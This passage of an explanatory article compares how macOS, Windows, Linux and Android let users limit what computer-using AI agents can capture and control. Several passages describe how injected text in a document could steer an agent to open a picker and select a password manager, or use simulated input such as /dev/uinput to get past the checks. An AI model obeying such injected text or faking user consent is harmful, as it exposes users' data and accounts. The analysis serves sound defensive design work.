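Apple and Microsoft offer similar pickers, but only for capture. Apple's belongs to ScreenCaptureKit, the Mac's screen-capture framework, and arrived with macOS 14 in 2023. The user chooses a window, an app or a screen in a system panel, and the requesting app can then capture it without the broader Screen Recording permission. An agent that only needs to read a contract could use this picker. The agents that control a Mac's screen ask for the broader permission instead.

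Windows has had a capture picker since 2018. It draws a border around the captured window to show the user what the app is recording. But ordinary desktop programs can capture a window without opening the picker, so it protects the user only from programs that use it.

macOS 27 appears to rename the Accessibility list "Device Control and Data Access", which describes the permission more accurately but doesn't narrow it. The macOS 27.3 beta does narrow it, with a per-app control for automation tools. If Apple releases the control in this form, macOS will enforce a limit that Claude and Codex now enforce in their own code, though the limit will still apply to whole apps rather than individual documents.

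### Android's system for agents

Android lets users grant screen capture and input together. Android Developers' *Android Computer Control* describes a framework in which an assistant requests permission to operate up to six apps, one after another. Android shows a permission dialog and, if the user agrees, runs the apps on a separate virtual display, where the assistant can take screenshots and send taps, swipes and text. Only one session can be active at a time, and the user can take over, for example to confirm a payment.

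Android Authority reported that the system can create a second, interactive copy of the virtual display, so the user can watch and operate the app without interrupting the assistant. Resizing the original display could force the app to restart in the middle of the task.

Few agents can use the framework. An agent has to come preloaded on the device, and the operating system must recognise its digital certificate, so a user can't install an agent from another company and give it the same access. These rules strictly limit which agents are trusted, but they don't make a trusted agent any better at recognising injected text.

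How firmly Android confines a session to the selected apps depends on a setting. Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, describes three versions in Android's code:

| Policy | What the session can open |
|---|---|
| None | Everything except the app that handles permissions |
| Relaxed | The selected apps, and any app without its own launch icon |
| Strict | Only the selected apps |

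If the assistant taps a link in an approved mail app, the first policy could let the browser open in the session. The other two should keep it out unless the user had also selected the browser. The relaxed policy makes sense because many Android apps rely on small system components, such as file choosers, that have no icon. Neither the commit nor Google's guide states which policy ships on phones.

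The guide is also unclear about how long permission lasts. It says the dialog appears when the framework first tries to interact with an app, but also that requesting a session triggers it. The first description suggests that permission can carry over to later sessions, while the second suggests that the user approves each one.

The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the user selects | Does the selection limit input? | Main way around the limit |
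|---|---|---|---|
| Linux portals | Windows or screens, and types of input device | No, input can reach other windows | Kernel input devices and accessibility control |
| Apple's picker | A window, an app or a screen | No | The Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions |
| Windows' picker | A window or a screen | No | Ordinary capture functions |
| Android Computer Control | Up to six apps | Yes, by app | A loose policy on which apps can open |

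### When choosing a window gives permission

These pickers resemble an older proposal for replacing permission prompts. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) suggested letting people grant access through actions they would take anyway. Apps would contain buttons controlled by the operating system, and pressing the camera button would let the app use the camera without a separate prompt. The same idea works for windows, because a user who selects the budget window in a picker both identifies it and allows access to it.

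The idea works well at the start of an agent's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to complete an expense report and selects the spreadsheet. This shows what the agent should work on without making the user read a long list of permissions. But if the agent later finds that a hotel receipt is missing, it needs to search the mail app, which the user did not select.

If the agent can select the mail app itself, the selection no longer shows what the user wants. Instructions injected into the spreadsheet could lead the agent to open the picker and choose the password manager, and the system would treat those clicks as the user's consent. The picker must therefore ignore simulated input. A compositor can do this because, according to the *EI Protocol documentation*, it can distinguish input sent through libei from physical input. Ordinary apps can't make this distinction, so a picker built into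 an app couldn't ignore simulated input. The compositor couldn't reliably ignore it either if the agent used /dev/uinput.

A file dialog raises the same difficulty inside an approved app. When a user of a sandboxed Linux app chooses a file in the portal's dialog, the app gains access to that file. If an agent operates the dialog, it decides which files the app can read. Blocking simulated clicks there would leave that decision to the user, but the agent would then need the user's help to attach a file such as a receipt.

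*Overhaul*, by Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, proposes a related method for existing desktop programs. The system allows a program to access sensitive resources, such as a camera, only if the request comes soon after the user interacts with that program. That works for a video call, which usually starts with a click. An agent may work for half an hour without user input, so the system would refuse most of its requests. If simulated clicks counted as interaction, the system would allow nearly all of those requests.

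The remaining option is for the agent to ask for a window and the user to choose it in a picker. This is safer, but it brings back the interruptions that user-driven access control was meant to avoid, and it doesn't work if the user has left the computer. A picker may still be better than an ordinary prompt. If injected text makes the agent ask for the payroll file, the user has to find and select that window, which takes more thought than pressing "Allow". Anthropic's experiment with planted commands used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show whether people would notice more of the commands with a picker.

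Letting the user select several apps in advance, as Android does, reduces interruptions. For the expense report, the user could select the spreadsheet, the PDF viewer and the mail app at the start. The agent would then have access to the mail app even if it never needed to look for a receipt.

Some of this debate is older than computer-using agents. In 2014, LWN reported on two ways to give Wayland programs special powers: assign them to particular programs in advance, or work out the user's intention while the program runs. Peres thought Wayland needed both. Android's framework uses both, with a list of trusted assistants and a dialog for the apps they try to use.

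### The app still has the user's authority

Suppose the expense report is finished and the user has selected only the mail window so that the agent can send the report to a manager. Even if the compositor perfectly limited both capture and input to that window, the agent could still send the report to the wrong person, because the compositor has no information about what a click will do in the mail app.

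Android has the same limitation. Its virtual display separates the agent's work from the user's screen, but the apps running there use their existing data and accounts. A ride-hailing app can charge the user's saved card whether the user or the agent taps the button.

App makers can offer agents narrower access. Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes AppFunctions, which let an app provide individual functions for an agent to call. A mail app could provide a function that finds receipts but none that sends messages. But if the user also lets the agent operate the app through Computer Control, the agent can still press "Send".
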